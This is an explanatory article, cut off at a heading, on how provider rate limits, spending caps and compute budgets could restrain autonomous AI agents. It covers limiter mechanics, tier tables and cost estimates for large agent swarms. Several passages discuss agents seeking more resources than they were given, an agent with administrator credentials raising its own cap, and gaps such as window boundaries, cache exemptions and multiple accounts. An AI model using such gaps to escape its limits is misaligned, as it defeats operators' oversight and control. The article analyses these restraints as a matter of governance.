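# Rate limits, usage quotas and compute budgets as restraints on autonomous AI use

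## What usage limits are and why they might restrain an agent

Companies that run AI models for other people cap how much each customer may use them. The cap may apply to requests per minute, total use per week or the monthly bill. Web services had such limits long before language models, but they have drawn new interest because much of the use now comes from agents. An agent is a model running in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out with a software tool, reads the result and repeats, for hours if nothing stops it. One operator can run many agents at once. If an agent needs the model for every step, a limit on access to the model is, in principle, also a limit on the agent.

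### What an agent consumes

Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and making the model is called training. The model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word, and providers measure and bill most use by the token. A customer opens an account with the provider, and the customer's software reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), a channel for programs rather than people. Each request includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, both treat the customer as an "organisation" that can divide its use among workspaces or projects.

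*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's programming agent works. The software sends instructions to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs the command, appends the output to everything that came before, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, and a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

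Anthropic's *Task budgets* gives an example in which a developer asks Claude to audit a code repository for security problems. Claude uses 5,000 tokens to think and write a command that checks the software's components for known flaws. The developer's program runs the command and sends back 2,800 tokens of output. Claude then uses 4,000 tokens on more thinking and a search command, receives 1,200 tokens of results, and writes a 6,000-token report. Because the program resends the whole history with each of the three requests, the input grows much faster than the new material does, from about 20 tokens in the first request to 7,800 in the second and 13,000 in the third.

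Real jobs can be far larger. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of the economics of programming agents, cites a benchmark of very long software tasks on which the average attempt used 27.2 million tokens, on the order of a thousand times as many as the audit. Running agents in parallel multiplies token use further. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a coordinating agent hands subtasks to specialised agents that each run their own loop.

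### Kinds of limit

Four kinds of limit bear on this consumption. They differ in what they count, over what period, and who sets them.

| Limit | What it counts | Over what period | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Requests or tokens | A short interval, usually a minute | The provider; a customer can often set a lower one for part of its organisation |
| Usage quota | Total use | Hours, a week or a month | The provider |
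| Spending cap | Money | Usually a calendar month | The provider, the customer, or both |
| Compute budget | Tokens, chip-hours or their cost | The length of a task or run, or an organisation's planning period | The customer, or the developer of the agent |

Companies do not use these names consistently. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists requests per day as a rate limit, and OpenAI's monthly "usage limit" is a sum of money.

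How much of a limit a task uses also depends on what the limit counts. The security audit takes three requests, with roughly 20,800 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. It uses 19,000 tokens of Anthropic's task budget, which counts each piece of text once, however often the program resends it. An agent can therefore reach one limit while well inside another. In OpenAI's example, a customer allowed 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute can use up the request allowance with twenty tiny requests while using very few tokens.

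Several limits usually apply at once, one inside another. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists standard monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000, depending on the customer's tier, and each customer can set a lower one. OpenAI's customers can cap an organisation, a project or a single key, according to *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*. Within these limits, the agent's own software may have a budget. Docker's tool for building agents lets a developer cap a run in money, tokens or working time, according to Docker's *Budget*, but a run has no budget unless the developer declares one.

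Any of these limits can be hard or soft. A hard cap blocks further use once the count reaches it, while a soft cap only triggers a warning, slower service or a higher charge. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes both kinds. A spend alert sends a notification while traffic continues, and a hard spend limit makes further requests fail. Use can slightly exceed even a hard cap. OpenAI warns that enforcement lags a little behind spending. In *Budgets*, an Anthropic guide, Avilla (2026) gave a research agent a cap of ten cents, and it stopped at twelve because the platform enforces the cap only between model requests.

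Anthropic describes its task budget as "a soft hint, not a hard cap". The model receives a running countdown of its remaining tokens and uses it to pace its work, but it may exceed the budget. A separate setting places a hard limit on the output of each request.

### What the limits are for

Few usage limits exist to restrain agents. Their most basic purpose is to manage capacity, because providers have a finite number of chips. OpenAI explains that one customer's excessive requests could slow the service for everyone else, and that a general surge could strain its servers. Anthropic also cites managing capacity and sharing resources fairly.

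Limits also protect revenue. A subscriber on a flat fee can use more inference than the fee covers, and a customer with a large unpaid bill may never settle it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives this as a reason in its account of rate limits, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern models in use, lists billing as a current use of rate limiting, along with abuse prevention and capacity allocation. OpenAI's tiers look like credit control. A customer that has bought $5 of credit in total may use $500 a month, and this allowance rises to $5,000 once total purchases reach $100 and to $200,000 once they reach $500. Customers also have reason to want a ceiling on their bills, and Anthropic does mention unintentional overspending.

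Usage limits are also meant to prevent abuse, which can mean several things. OpenAI's example is someone who floods the API to overload it, which harms the service and its other customers. Anthropic starts new organisations on lower limits partly to prevent fraud. Neither example quite covers a customer who pays on time, stays within every limit and uses the model to hurt a third party. OpenAI comes closer when it advises developers who build on its models to set a limit for each end user against "automated and high-volume misuse", and to consider a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds it.

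Restraining autonomy, the purpose that matters most here, appears mainly in security guidance. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, and its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* deals with models that have more functions, permissions or independence than their job requires. It says that rate limiting will not prevent the problem but will reduce the number of undesirable actions in a given time, which gives monitoring a better chance of catching them before they do serious damage. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 edition of the list ranks excessive agency third and gives "unbounded consumption" its own entry. Separating the two seems right, because an agent can consume an enormous amount without doing anything wrong, or do something very wrong while consuming very little. Bhati proposes more broadly that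 an organisation should treat an agent's autonomy as a "budgeted privilege", with separate budgets for money and compute, for risk, and for the human attention the agent will need.

A limit built for one of these purposes may serve another badly. A per-minute limit smooths the load on a provider's servers, but an agent that stays just under it can run day and night. Anthropic leaves most reused input out of its per-minute count because prompt caching lets it avoid processing the same text again. This is a sensible way to share capacity, but an agent's input consists largely of its own history, so the agents that run longest can use the most input under the same limit. The limits also loosen as a customer pays more, and Anthropic's largest customers, on negotiated terms, have no monthly spending cap. That makes sense for selling a service but is odd for a restraint. Conversely, a budget on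 a single run may stop an agent stuck in a loop, but it does nothing to share capacity among customers who start thousands of runs.

### The argument in four links

The case for usage limits as a restraint on agents needs all of the following to be true:

1. Every step an agent takes uses inference.
2. That inference passes through a meter.
3. The meter counts per actor.
4. The cap lies below the amount of use that does harm.

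If all four hold, nobody can do the harm without first reaching the cap, but the argument fails if any one of them does not hold.

In the loop Bolin describes, the model has to run before the agent can choose what to do next, so every decision uses inference. But one decision can set off many actions, so not every action needs its own inference. In Avilla's demonstration, the agent began by writing a short script containing a list of search queries, and ten web searches followed. The agent produced only 606 tokens of output before reaching the cap. A program that an agent writes and leaves running may keep acting with no further inference.

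When a commercial provider serves the model, it meters the agent's inference. Ansari finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all produce a usage record for each request, which the provider uses for billing and keeps. But anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model (one whose parameters its developer has published), and then no outside party measures the usage.

**Usage is counted per actor.** Anthropic and OpenAI count usage by organisation. A company with a thousand agents in one organisation therefore has one counter for all of them, as the argument requires, but a person who controls ten organisations has ten counters. Conversely, a firm whose app serves a million strangers through one account has one counter for everybody, so its limit with the provider cannot single out a stranger who misuses the app. Ansari distinguishes the developer of a model, the deployer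 who builds a service on it and the end user for much the same reason, since any of them might be the adversary.

A usage cap can prevent a harm only if it is lower than the usage the harm requires, and that amount varies widely from one harm to another. OWASP describes a malicious email that tricks an AI assistant into searching the user's inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. This would probably take only a few model calls, and no workable token limit is that low. The rate limit OWASP suggests for this case applies to sending mail, not to the model. Fraud that depends on thousands of tailored conversations needs more inference as the number of victims grows. For that sort of harm, a cap could be set below the dangerous amount, if someone knew what the amount was.

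OWASP makes a weaker version of the argument. A cap only has to slow the agent enough for someone to notice and step in, even if it doesn't make the harm impossible. This works only if somebody is watching and can act in time.

### Three situations

How much weight each link has to bear depends on who is pushing against the limit.

The simplest case is an agent that keeps running by mistake. Avilla writes that an unattended agent "has no natural stopping point on cost": a research task goes on to fetch another hundred pages, or a programming agent retries an unreliable test until morning. Long runs also often achieve nothing. Bhati notes that on the benchmark with the 27.2-million-token average, no system tested in the original study solved more than 30 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt. In this case nobody is trying to get round the limit. The operator wants the agent to stop and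 would gladly have set a cap in advance, so a budget inside the operator's own software is as useful as any limit the provider imposes.

An operator who directs agents to do harm will not be held back by a budget that the operator sets and can raise at will. Lazer and colleagues describe agents that scout targets, adapt their methods of attack and coordinate campaigns to deceive people. Only limits that somebody else controls can restrain an operator with such aims, who also has a motive to look for more accounts or another supplier. When an attacker hijacks an agent, as in the mailbox example, the attacker directs the agent but the inference is charged to the victim's account, so the victim's own caps can still limit the attack.

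The remaining possibility is an agent that seeks more resources than it was given. It may do this without malice, because more inference, money or machines would help it finish a long task. Here the operator and the provider both want the cap to hold, so the cap must be one that the agent cannot change or bypass. A cut-off on the provider's servers works without the model's cooperation, unlike a countdown that the model uses to pace itself. OpenAI lets people change a spend limit only if they have permission to manage the organisation, project or key concerned. An agent without that permission cannot raise its own cap, but one whose operator has given it an administrator's credentials may be able to.

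## How a provider's rate limiter works

A rate limiter is a program on the provider's servers that controls whether a request reaches the model. It checks the size and timing of requests but not their purpose, so it treats a burst of requests for fraud the same as a burst of requests for homework help.

### From arrival to refusal

When an agent's software sends the output of a command back to the model, the limiter first matches the API key to an organisation and a workspace or project. It then has to work out the size of the request. It can count or estimate the input, but the length of the answer is unknown until the model has written it.

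Providers deal with this differently. Developers can cap the length of an answer by setting the max_tokens parameter. OpenAI counts either max_tokens or an estimate based on the number of characters in the request, whichever is larger, against the limit. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, serves models from several developers through its Bedrock service. It provisionally deducts the input plus the whole of max_tokens, according to its *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock*. The data platform Databricks also reserves room for the answer in advance, according to Microsoft. Anthropic estimates only the input at the start and counts output as the model produces it, so a high max_tokens doesn't affect the limit.

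The limiter checks the request against every limit that applies and refuses it if it would exceed any of them. The customer's software then receives HTTP error 429, the web's standard code for "too many requests", usually with a wait time in seconds. *Multiple Apps with Separate API Keys Under One OpenAI Account*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces one such message. The message lists a limit of one request per minute, one request already used, one requested, and a wait of one minute before trying again.

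If the request passes, the model runs and the limiter replaces its estimate with the actual use. In an example from AWS, a request has 3,000 tokens of ordinary input, 1,000 tokens of input that the service stores for reuse, and a max_tokens of 32,000, so the limiter deducts 36,000 tokens at the start. The model then writes only 1,000 tokens. Each of these counts as five on this model, so the final deduction is 9,000 tokens and the other 27,000 return to the customer's quota. With max_tokens at 1,250, the first deduction would have been 5,250 tokens and the final deduction would still have been 9,000.

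The setting matters a lot for parallel work. A customer with 360,000 tokens of allowance could start ten such requests at once at the higher setting and 68 at the lower one. But those 68 would eventually use 612,000 tokens of allowance, so a low reservation can let through more than the allowance covers. On a separate Bedrock address, described in AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint*, the limiter can also stop an answer partway through if the account runs out of output allowance, and the customer gets the unfinished text.

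A refusal's effect on an agent depends on which limit caused it. An ordinary rate-limit refusal delays the agent by seconds or minutes, and then it continues. OpenAI's official software libraries retry automatically after this kind of refusal. OpenAI recommends exponential backoff, which means waiting briefly after the first failure and longer after each further one, with a small random delay so that many programs don't all retry at the same moment. Resending continuously doesn't work, because refused requests still count towards the per-minute limit.

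A spending cap can stop an agent, whereas a rate limit on its own only slows it, unless the agent's software gives up after a set number of attempts. When a customer reaches the monthly cap for its tier, Anthropic also returns error 429, but the error does not specify a waiting time, and requests keep failing until the first of the next month unless the customer obtains a higher limit. OpenAI likewise warns that retrying after a spending error does not restore access.

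### The token bucket

Anthropic uses the token bucket algorithm. Its "tokens" are units of allowance, which may stand for requests or for tokens of text. The algorithm's two settings are the capacity C, which is the most allowance a customer can save up, and the refill rate r.

1. When a request arrives t seconds after the last update, the limiter sets the allowance to min(C, current + r·t).
2. If the request's size s is no larger than the allowance, the limiter subtracts s and lets the request through.
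3. Otherwise it refuses. If nothing else draws on the bucket, the request will fit after (s − allowance)/r seconds. A request larger than C will never fit.

Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 500,000 input tokens per minute on its Claude Fable models, which is a refill rate of about 8,333 tokens a second. Suppose C is one minute's allowance, the bucket is full, and a program sends thirty requests at once, each with 25,000 input tokens. The first twenty empty the bucket, and the limiter refuses the other ten. The bucket then regains enough for one more request every three seconds, so if the program times its retries well, all ten get through within thirty seconds.

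Over any period of T seconds, the bucket admits at most C + r·T tokens. In this example, that is a million tokens in the first minute, twice the nominal limit. Over a day it is 720 million plus the initial 500,000, so the burst hardly matters. C therefore limits the size of a burst, while r limits long-run use.

Anthropic says the allowance refills up to the customer's maximum, which fits the assumption about C. But it also warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one request per second, which amounts to a much smaller C. Two simultaneous requests could then produce an error even if the customer sent nothing else that minute. A smaller C would smooth out a swarm's activity without reducing the total it could do in a day by spacing out its requests.

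### Fixed and sliding windows

Limits over longer periods often use a simpler method, a fixed window, in which a counter returns to zero at a set time. Google resets the daily request quotas for its Gemini models at midnight Pacific time. The weakness of a fixed window is that a customer allowed 1,000 requests a day can send 1,000 just before midnight and another 1,000 just after.

A sliding window has no boundary to exploit, because it always counts the most recent stretch of time. Google uses a ten-minute sliding window to limit the rate of spending, and customers on its lowest paid tier may spend $10 within it. If a customer spends the whole $10 at noon, the next request has to wait until about 12:10, when that spending drops out of the window. A token bucket with a capacity of $10 and a refill of $1 a minute allows the same long-run average, but it would let the customer spend another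 dollar at 12:01, and up to $20 in the first ten minutes.

For an agent that runs all day, that average is the relevant figure. A customer who spends steadily at Google's $10 limit reaches the tier's overall billing cap of $250 in 250 minutes, a little over four hours.

### What the limits count

An agent is restrained by whichever limit it reaches first, which is rarely the limit on requests. At OpenAI's lowest paid tier, the main GPT models allow 5,000 requests and a million tokens per minute. An agent would reach both limits together only if its average request counted as 200 tokens. The last request in the security audit described earlier had 13,000 tokens of input, and at that size the token limit permits only about 76 of the 5,000 requests.

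The monthly limit can be tighter still. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists input tokens at $10 per million, with cached tokens at a tenth of that price. A customer on the lowest paid tier who sent a million uncached input tokens every minute would use up the $500 monthly allowance in 50 minutes. A top-tier customer sending 40 million a minute would use up the $200,000 allowance in eight hours and twenty minutes. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, so a run that included output would end sooner. On these figures, the monthly limit restricts how long a large job can run at the speed the per-minute limit allows.

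Some providers also set daily totals. AWS, for example, has a quota on the tokens an account uses per day across all models. A daily total is better suited to restraining an agent than a per-minute limit, since it can stop an agent that stays just under the per-minute rate around the clock.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, limits only concurrency, the number of requests in progress at one time, rather than requests or tokens per minute. Its *Rate Limit & Isolation* sets the cap at 500 for its v4-pro model and 2,500 for its flash model. A request counts toward the cap from the moment the customer sends it until the answer is complete. A cap of 500 therefore allows 1,000 requests a minute if the average answer takes 30 seconds, and 250 if it takes two minutes. This comes closer than any token limit to capping the size of a swarm, but an agent waiting for a tool to finish doesn't count toward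 the cap, so a swarm can have more than 500 agents.

OpenAI limits how fast a customer's usage can grow, as well as how high it can go. As a rule of thumb, a customer who has reached a million input tokens a minute should increase traffic by no more than 50 per cent every fifteen minutes. A faster increase can trigger a 429 error labelled "slow_down", even if the customer is within every other limit. At that pace, growing from one million tokens a minute to 40 million takes over two hours. OpenAI presents the rule as a way to handle rapid increases in traffic, but it would also slow the start of a very large swarm, and two hours may be long enough for somebody to notice.

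Work that can wait goes through a separate batch queue with its own limits. OpenAI's queue for GPT-6 Astra holds 3 million tokens at the lowest paid tier and 15 billion at the highest, and OpenAI charges half price for batch work. Anthropic instead limits the number of queued requests, to between 200,000 and 500,000 depending on the tier. Batch queues suit bulk work very well, such as writing a hundred thousand separate messages, but they suit an agent's loop badly because each step depends on the result of the one before. A customer who has reached the ordinary per-minute limit can still use the batch queue.

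### Whether cached input counts

Anthropic counts input toward the limit when the service first writes it to the cache, but not when the service later reads it from there. AWS applies the same rule to Bedrock. OpenAI's formula uses the length of the whole request and doesn't deduct cached text, so cached input presumably counts in full. Google's rate-limit guide doesn't mention an exemption either.

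If a share h of the input comes from the cache, a limit of L uncached tokens a minute permits L/(1 − h) input tokens a minute in total. In Anthropic's example, a limit of 2 million and a cached share of 80 per cent allow 10 million tokens a minute. A cached share of 95 per cent would allow 40 million.

When cached input doesn't count towards the input limit, output becomes the tighter limit for many agents. In Anthropic's published tables, the output limit is always a fifth of the input limit. Suppose an agent resends 200,000 tokens of history at each step and writes 1,000 new ones, under per-minute limits of 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens. Without caching, each step uses 10 per cent of the input limit and 0.25 per cent of the output limit, so the customer can run ten steps a minute. If all but 3,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the input share falls to 0.15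 per cent, and the customer can run 400 steps a minute. Cached input still costs money, so it counts towards a spending cap.

### Who shares a limit

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all apply their main limits above the level of the API key, so a customer can't raise them by creating more keys. Google counts by project and DeepSeek by account. An organisation can divide its allowance internally. In Anthropic's example, a customer with 40,000 input tokens a minute restricts one workspace to 30,000, which leaves at least 10,000 for the others. The organisation's limit applies even when the workspace limits add up to more.

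Limits also apply separately to different models, so a customer's total allowance can be larger than any single limit. Anthropic's lowest standard tier has nine such limits, each for a model or group of models. Eight allow 2 million input tokens a minute and one allows 500,000, so a customer who used all nine at once could send 16.5 million input tokens a minute. Of these limits, only the monthly spending cap applies to the combined use of all the models.

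Usage counts are split further when a cloud company resells the model. AWS keeps separate quotas for its two Bedrock endpoints, even when both lead to the same model, and for each geographical region. These quotas track the load on particular servers, as intended, but anyone trying to restrain a single actor is left with several partial counts that are not necessarily added together.

Few provider limits apply to a customer's individual end users. DeepSeek lets a business label each request with an identifier for the end user. When a business has a raised concurrency limit, DeepSeek caps each identifier at the standard 500 or 2,500 concurrent requests. This partly addresses the problem of an app that serves many strangers through one account, provided the business labels its users honestly.

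### Tiers and current limits

New customers usually start with low limits and move up. Anthropic raises limits automatically based on usage history and the account's standing, and customers cannot buy a higher tier with a deposit. They can ask for more once they use at least half of their current limits, according to Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*. OpenAI publishes credit thresholds but no waiting period. Google requires $100 and three days since the first successful payment for Tier 2, and $1,000 and 30 days for Tier 3. It may still refuse an upgrade after a review. A waiting period is probably better than a payment requirement at screening out someone who opens an account for a short burst of abuse, since that person may have money but be in a hurry.

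The table gives the standard limits in the providers' documentation in late 2026.

| Provider and models | Date | Tier | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute | Cap in money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 November | Start | 4,000 | 2 million input, 400,000 output | $500 a month |
| | | Build | 10,000 | 5 million input, 1 million output | $1,000 a month |
| | | Scale | 13,000 | 10 million input, 2 million output | $200,000 a month |
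| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 together | 25 November | Start | 4,000 | 500,000 input, 100,000 output | Shared with Opus |
| | | Build | 10,000 | 1.5 million input, 300,000 output | Shared with Opus |
| | | Scale | 13,000 | 4 million input, 800,000 output | Shared with Opus |
| OpenAI, Astra, Sol and Terra | 24 November | Build | 5,000 | 1 million | $500 a month |
| | | Launch | 10,000 | 4 million | $5,000 a month |
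| | | Grow | 15,000 | 40 million | $200,000 a month |
| Google, Gemini | 2 October | Tier 1 | Shown only in the customer's account | Shown only in the customer's account | $10 per ten minutes; $250 overall |
| | | Tier 2 | As above | As above | $50 per ten minutes; $2,000 overall |
| | | Tier 3 | As above | As above | $200 per ten minutes; $20,000 to $100,000 or more overall |
| DeepSeek, v4-pro and flash | 26 November | None | None; 500 (v4-pro) or 2,500 (flash) at once | None | None listed |

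The providers' figures are not directly comparable because they treat cached input differently. All the providers can also refuse requests from customers who are under their limits when servers are busy, and Anthropic describes its figures as maximums rather than guarantees. Some new Anthropic customers start in an Evaluation tier, with limits lower than those in the table.

Published rate limits go out of date quickly. Ansari's taxonomy, published in September 2026, lists Anthropic's Tier 1 limits as 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens per minute, and its Tier 4 limits as 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens. These figures came from documentation dated 22 May 2026 and are no longer current. Anthropic has dropped the numbered tiers, and the lowest standard tier for Claude Opus 5.5 now allows 4,000 requests and about 2 million input tokens per minute. The maximum request limit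 has risen to 13,000, while the maximum for input is still 10 million tokens.

The Tier 1 figure may have been wrong for Opus models even in May. On 6 May, 9to5Google's *Claude Code is getting higher usage limits, doubled for most users* reported a 1,500 per cent rise in Tier 1's input limit and a 900 per cent rise in its output limit. If the input limit started at 30,000 tokens, it would now be 480,000. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* attributes the increase to new computing capacity, including a data centre with more than 220,000 chips. It does not link the increase to a new judgement about how much use is safe. If limits depend on the supply of chips, they will tend to loosen as providers add capacity, whatever happens to the risks.

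Willison (2025), in *DeepSeek API Docs*, noted with surprise that DeepSeek did not limit its customers' request rate, which in theory allowed hundreds of parallel requests. The company now applies the concurrency caps in the table, but it will raise them free of charge for a customer whose business needs more.

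## How many agents fit under a limit

Providers state their limits in requests and tokens. How many agents fit under them depends on how often each agent calls the model and how much text it sends.

### The calculation

Suppose each agent makes q calls a minute, and each call uses u input tokens that count towards the limit and w output tokens. If the customer may use R requests, I input tokens and O output tokens a minute, the number of agents that can run at full speed is

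N = min( R/q, I/(q·u), O/(q·w) ).

An agent that makes 4 calls a minute with 50,000 input tokens each sends 200,000 input tokens a minute, so a limit of 10 million a minute allows 50 such agents. If 90 per cent of the input comes from the cache and the provider doesn't count it, each agent uses only 20,000 tokens of the limit, and 500 agents fit. The request limit is looser, since 4,000 requests a minute would allow 1,000 agents, and the 13,000 that Anthropic now pairs with 10 million input tokens on its newest models would allow 3,250.

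If each call also writes 1,000 tokens, the agent uses 4,000 output tokens a minute. An input limit of 10 million tokens a minute comes with an output limit of 2 million, which again allows 500 agents. These agents would reach both limits together, so caching more than 90 per cent of the input would not make room for more.

The old limits were far tighter. Ansari recorded Anthropic's lowest tier in May 2026 as 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute. That request limit would allow twelve agents, but the input limit would not allow even one without caching, because a single call of 50,000 tokens exceeds the whole minute's allowance. With 90 per cent caching, one agent could run continuously, provided it built up its history in small steps.

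Other providers' limits fit different numbers of the same agent. OpenAI presumably counts cached input in full, so its highest standard limit of 40 million tokens a minute allows just under 200 of these agents, no matter how much of their input is cached. Under DeepSeek's cap of 500 simultaneous requests, the number depends on how long each call takes. If a call takes ten seconds, each agent has a request in progress for 40 seconds of every minute, and 750 agents fit.

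N is the number of agents that can run at full speed, but a customer can start more. If a limit has room for 500 agents and a customer runs a thousand, each would run at about half speed. Per-minute limits therefore cap the agents' combined work, not the number of agents. Anthropic has one limit that comes closer to capping the number. Its service for hosting agents allows each customer at most 300 requests a minute to create agents, sessions and similar resources. This only slows the launch, since creating 2,000 sessions would take about seven minutes.

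### How much real agents use

The example's assumptions are close to what researchers have measured, at least for programming. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, a study of GitHub Copilot traffic in June 2026, covers 761 million model calls and 95 trillion tokens, or about 125,000 tokens a call. *TraceLab* (2026), which examined sessions with Anthropic's and OpenAI's programming agents, found that 95.7 per cent of input came from the cache. These figures imply about 5,400 counted input tokens per call, compared with 5,000 in the example.

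Caching also works better when no person is involved. In *TraceLab*, the cached share was 97.5 per cent for steps that followed a tool result and 84.4 per cent for steps that followed a message from the user. The share drops because people pause, and the provider discards the stored text after a while. After a ten-minute pause in one session, the service had to process much of the history again. *TokTier* (2026) cites a cached share of 94.2 per cent for a public set of fully autonomous runs. A limit that exempts cached input therefore restrains an unattended agent less than one that keeps stopping for instructions, which is the opposite of what a restraint on autonomy should do.

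At the high end, *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that averaged 480,000 input tokens per request. Because 99.3 per cent came from the cache, only about 3,400 would count towards the input limit. If each agent made four requests a minute, a limit of 10 million tokens a minute would allow about 740 agents. That is more than in the example, although each agent sends nearly ten times as much text.

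Caching can also fail. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran the same job on DeepSeek V4 Flash with two programming agents and calculated a cost of $0.08 a run with one and $1.86 with the other. Caching accounted for most of the difference. With the expensive agent, none of 338 requests read more than half its input from the cache, but with a slightly newer version of the model, 296 of 303 did. If a limit doesn't count cached input, a fault like this could cut the number of agents that fit under it several-fold.

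The number of calls per minute is harder to estimate. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a swarm run by Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, that made 10 million tool calls in a week, or about 1,000 a minute. The swarm had around 2,000 agents at its peak, so if it had stayed that size all week, each agent would have made about one tool call every two minutes. Agents that compile large programs spend a lot of time waiting. At half a call a minute, with the other assumptions unchanged, the limit of 10 million input tokens would allow 400 uncached agents or 4,000 cached ones.

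### What the agents cost

The token counts and total cost in Sumner (2026), *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, imply that Claude Fable 5 has the same prices as GPT-6 Astra, which are $10 per million tokens for uncached input, $1 for cached input and $50 for output. Ignoring any surcharge for writing to the cache, a call in the example costs 14.5 cents with 90 per cent caching and 55 cents without caching. An agent making 5,760 calls a day costs about $835 a day with caching and $3,170 without.

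The table applies this to Anthropic's current limits for Claude Fable 5.2, assuming it costs the same as Fable 5.

| Tier | Agents without caching | Agents with 90% caching | Daily cost of the cached agents | Time until they reach the monthly cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 25 | $20,900 | 34 minutes |
| Build | 7 | 75 | $62,600 | 23 minutes |
| Scale | 20 | 200 | $167,000 | 29 hours |

The spending cap is far tighter than the per-minute limits. On the Start tier, the $500 cap pays for one cached agent to run for about 14 hours. On the Scale tier, the per-minute limits allow 200 agents, but the $200,000 cap pays for only eight running all month.

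Caching affects the two kinds of limit differently. At these prices, an agent that sends 480,000 tokens per call would cost about $3,100 a day, nearly all of it for cached input. The per-minute limit allows more of these agents than of the ones in the example, but the monthly cap covers only two running all month instead of eight. A spending cap therefore tracks total work more closely, though it will allow more agents as prices fall.

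### What large runs have used

In January 2026 Cursor reported that hundreds of agents had worked for close to a week on a web browser, writing more than a million lines of code. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* puts the total at "trillions of tokens" and gives no cost. In Willison's (2026) interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Lin said that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak, roughly 300 per machine. Two trillion tokens in one week would be about 198 million a minute, five times OpenAI's highest standard limit today. Spread over the project's three weeks, it would be 66 million a minute, still above that limit. A run of that size would need negotiated limits or more than one account.

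A smaller part of the project would have fitted easily under the limit. A screenshot in Willison's account shows one swarm after nearly 46 hours, with 9 planning agents, 111 tasks in progress, 12.9 billion tokens sent and 514 million received. That averages 4.7 million input tokens a minute. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, the tokens would cost about $155,000 without caching, or $44,000 if the share of input tokens cached were the same as *TraceLab* found.

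The accounts of Anthropic's two experiments are clearer. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that spent two weeks writing a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run. They used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, which cost just under $20,000. Together they averaged about 99,000 input tokens a minute, a twentieth of the lowest standard limit for Claude Opus 5.5.

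Sumner used about 64 agents at a time to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another in 11 days. The job took 5.9 billion uncached input tokens, 72 billion cached ones and 690 million output tokens, which would cost about $165,000 at standard prices. That averages 372,000 uncached input tokens and 44,000 output tokens a minute, which is within the Start tier's limits for Fable, but at the average rate of spending the tier's $500 would have run out in 48 minutes. Changes to the code peaked at 695 in an hour, against an average of about 25, so the busiest periods may well have needed a higher tier. Anthropic owns Bun, so Sumner may not have faced customer limits at all.

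GitHub's rewrite of the software behind its Copilot agent was slower. It produced 800,000 lines of code, according to Toub's *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026). InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and involved human review and 128 separate batches of changes. Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) notes that headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 in tokens. That spending averages roughly $35,000 a month, a small part of the top tier's allowance.

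Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, announced in January 2026 that its Kimi K2.5 model could direct up to 100 subagents making up to 1,500 tool calls in total. If each tool call needed one model call like those in the example, the job would cost about $220 at the prices above, and two such jobs would fit under a $500 cap. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, took 60 hours and about $100,000 to find a way to halve the scheme's effective key strength.

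| Run | Agents at once | Duration | Cost | Time needed under a cap of $1,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser | About 2,000 at peak | About a week | – | – |
| C compiler | 16 | 2 weeks | Just under $20,000 | 20 months |
| Bun rewrite | About 64 at peak | 11 days | About $165,000 | Nearly 14 years |
| Copilot rewrite | – | 14.5 weeks | About $120,000 | 10 years |
| Attack on HAWK | – | 60 hours | About $100,000 | Over 8 years |

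Every run with a known cost would exceed a $1,000 monthly cap but fit within a $200,000 one. So for work on this scale, a customer's tier matters more than the exact per-minute limits. Reaching the top tier isn't necessarily hard, given OpenAI's low purchase threshold.

The number of agents is also a poor guide to what a swarm can achieve. When Cursor's agents coordinated through a shared file, 20 of them did only as much as two or three working freely. Carlini's 16 agents at one stage all fixed the same bug and overwrote one another's changes. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that one person directing a single agent built a basic browser in three days with 20,000 lines of code. Cursor's browser was more ambitious but unfinished, and one of the company's engineers told Fortune (2026) that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today". Limiting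 a swarm to a tenth of its size might reduce what it achieves by much less than nine-tenths.

### Harms that need volume and harms that don't

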